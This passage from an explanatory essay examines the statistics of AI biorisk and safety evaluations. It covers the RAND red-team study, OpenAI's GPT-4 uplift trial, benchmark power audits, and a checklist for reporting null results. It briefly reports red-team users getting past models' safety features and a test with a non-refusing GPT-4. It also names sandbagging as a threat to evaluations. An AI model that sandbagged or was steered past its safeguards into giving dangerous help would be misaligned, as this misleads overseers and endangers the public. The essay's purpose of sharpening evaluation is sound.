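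The main comparison was between four teams without language models and eight with them. With that many teams, a one-sided test at an alpha of 5 percent has 80 percent power only if the true difference is at least about 1.6 times the standard deviation of scores among similar teams. Each scenario had three teams, one of them without AI. If AI made no difference, the team without it would rank last in all four scenarios about 1.2 percent of the time, and in at least three about 11 percent of the time. A test based on these ranks could therefore reach significance only if the team without AI came last in every scenario.

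Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models available in summer 2023. They acknowledged that differences in the teams' skills probably affected the scores much more than access to a language model did, and recommended that future studies use more people and more models and reduce unhelpful variation between teams.

According to Walsh (2024), one of the study's three extra teams consisted of experienced language model users, whom the researchers added after noticing that other teams were struggling to get past the models' safety features. This team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. One team cannot establish an effect, but its score suggests that weak elicitation could have contributed to the null result. No team in either group produced a plan that the experts considered likely to succeed, so the study also had little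 chance to show whether AI could turn an unworkable plan into a workable one.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five questions about different stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students.

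OpenAI reported that these differences were not statistically significant and that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". It had run separate tests for each task, group and measure of performance, and used a Bonferroni correction. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was inappropriate because it is meant for testing many unrelated hypotheses, while this study had one obvious question, whether access to a language model made people more accurate. In his view, the result should have worried readers more than it reassured them.

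The correction substantially reduced the power of this small study. With 25 people in each half of a group, an uncorrected one-sided test of a single task has 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 0.71 standard deviations. If OpenAI had corrected only for the ten accuracy tests (five tasks in two groups), power to detect that difference would have fallen to about 44 percent. A single test of each person's total accuracy avoids the correction and averages out some of the variation between tasks.

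Marcus was therefore right that total accuracy was the better main outcome, but some of his other evidence is weaker than he suggested. He said that more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it on each of the five tasks, and that the chance of five coin flips all landing the same way is 1 in 32. But the same experts did all five tasks, so a few stronger experts assigned to the GPT-4 group by chance could have raised its results on every task. He also cited one task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, against one of 25 without it. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided *p*-value of 0.17 for that difference.

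Choosing total accuracy after seeing that it would be significant is also a problem. An evaluator who chooses among several outcomes once the results are known can usually find one to support either conclusion. Evaluators can avoid this by naming the main outcome beforehand, as happened in the 2025 laboratory trial.

Even without this dispute, a non-significant result would not have justified the words "at most", which describe an upper limit. Supporting that limit requires a confidence bound below a margin that someone has defended as mild. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem, writing that the study could detect only very large effects, that nobody knew what size of increase would be dangerous, and that common statistical methods guard against false positives even though false negatives may be more harmful.

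Larger samples are harder to obtain in this field than in most others. OpenAI kept its study small partly because each participant would learn more about creating biological threats. Quadrupling the number of participants would halve the minimum detectable effect, but it would also expose four times as many people to the information. Evaluators therefore have a reason to use harmless substitute tasks, as in the laboratory trial, though they must then argue that the tasks represent the real danger.

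These studies are mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023. RAND itself later published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Examples can show that a model gives useful guidance, but measuring how much it adds to what users can find on the internet requires a comparison.

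### Audits of published evaluations

Two papers from 2026 examine whether published safety evaluations contain enough trials to support their claims. Kaur calculated what eight widely used sets of test prompts could show at various assumed rates of harmful output, and the table covers four of those sets. The third column shows each set's power to detect a drop in the harmful-output rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The next two columns show how often a model with the stated rate would produce no harmful output, and the last shows the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the rate after a run with no harmful output.

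| Test set | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | Chance of a clean run at 1% | Chance of a clean run at 0.1% | Upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | Under 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

None of the eight sets reaches 80 percent power for this comparison, but seven are large enough to rule out a rate of 1 percent if no prompt produces harmful output. None is large enough to rule out a rate of 0.1 percent. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common kinds of harm and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

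The size of the shortfall depends on which rate would be unacceptable. If that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful output would cut its odds relative to a rate half as large by less than half. Kaur recommends that evaluators stop trying to certify such categories with larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The calculations are easy to check because they depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed rate. The assumed rates are less certain, because Kaur took them from a few published estimates and applied them to every set. A prompt that draws harmful output from one model may have no effect on another. Kaur says the specific power figures are sensitive to these assumptions, but that the broad difference between rates of 1 percent and 0.01 percent is robust.

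The eight sets also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too often. The 2,100 SafetyBench questions are a multiple-choice, Chinese-language subset that excludes items containing highly sensitive keywords. A clean result on either set would not bound the rate at which a model gives dangerous help, however many questions the set contained. The table is best read as a guide to what samples of these sizes could show. The paper has a single author, who works at the research arm of a software security company, and its conclusions about current practice would benefit from an independent check.

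Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their threshold tests to published results and report that several widely cited findings that a capability is absent are underpowered. They do not identify these evaluations in their abstract. Their conclusion depends on thresholds they inferred from the accompanying policy claims, and different readers could infer different thresholds from the same wording.

A test with too few trials may have no power at all to support a claim that a capability is absent. An evaluator who runs 100 trials cannot rule out a success rate of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, because even 100 failures leave an upper bound of 3 percent. Neither a model that lacks the capability nor a dangerous one could pass a test that requires ruling out that rate. If a developer still announces that the capability is absent, the test does not support that conclusion.

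Poor reporting often prevents readers from doing such calculations. Kaur reviewed nine developer documents from 2023 to May 2025, including the reports for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 1.5, and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. The review cannot show whether reporting has improved in developers' 2026 system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks.

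Developers could publish the missing numbers with very little effort. "No harmful outputs observed" could describe 20 trials or 20,000, for which the upper bounds on the success rate are 14 percent and 0.015 percent. A better statement would be: "The model produced no working exploit in 520 independent runs on randomly chosen tasks, so the success rate under this procedure is below 0.57 percent, with one-sided 95 percent confidence." It would still need a description of the procedure and evidence that it could have found the capability.

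### A checklist for null results

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields. One field is called "observed power", but Kaur defines it against an effect chosen in advance, so it does not simply restate the *p*-value. The shorter list below applies to both tests of a single model and comparisons between groups.

1. State the claim as a number. Name the threshold rate or the margin, explain why a smaller rate or effect would be acceptable, and show that the choice came before the results.
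2. Define one trial, including the number of attempts, the time allowed and the help available.
3. Report the exact number of successes and trials in each group, without replacing a small count with "0%".
4. Give an upper confidence bound and say whether it is one-sided or two-sided. For a comparison, give intervals for both the risk difference and the risk ratio.
5. Report power for the smallest effect that would matter, using the same test as the analysis. If the base rate turned out lower than planned, recalculate power with the actual rate.
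6. Say which trials are related, how strongly, and how the bound changes under other plausible correlations.
7. Describe the elicitation and give the results of a positive control.
8. List every exclusion, dropout and change of method, and say whether the evaluators knew the results when they decided on each one.
9. When testing for a difference between groups, report *p*-values with and without any correction for multiple tests, and identify the main outcome chosen in advance.
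10. Explain what evidence there is against sandbagging, and how the scoring treated cheating.
11. Limit the conclusion to the models, users and tasks tested, and say what change would require a new test.
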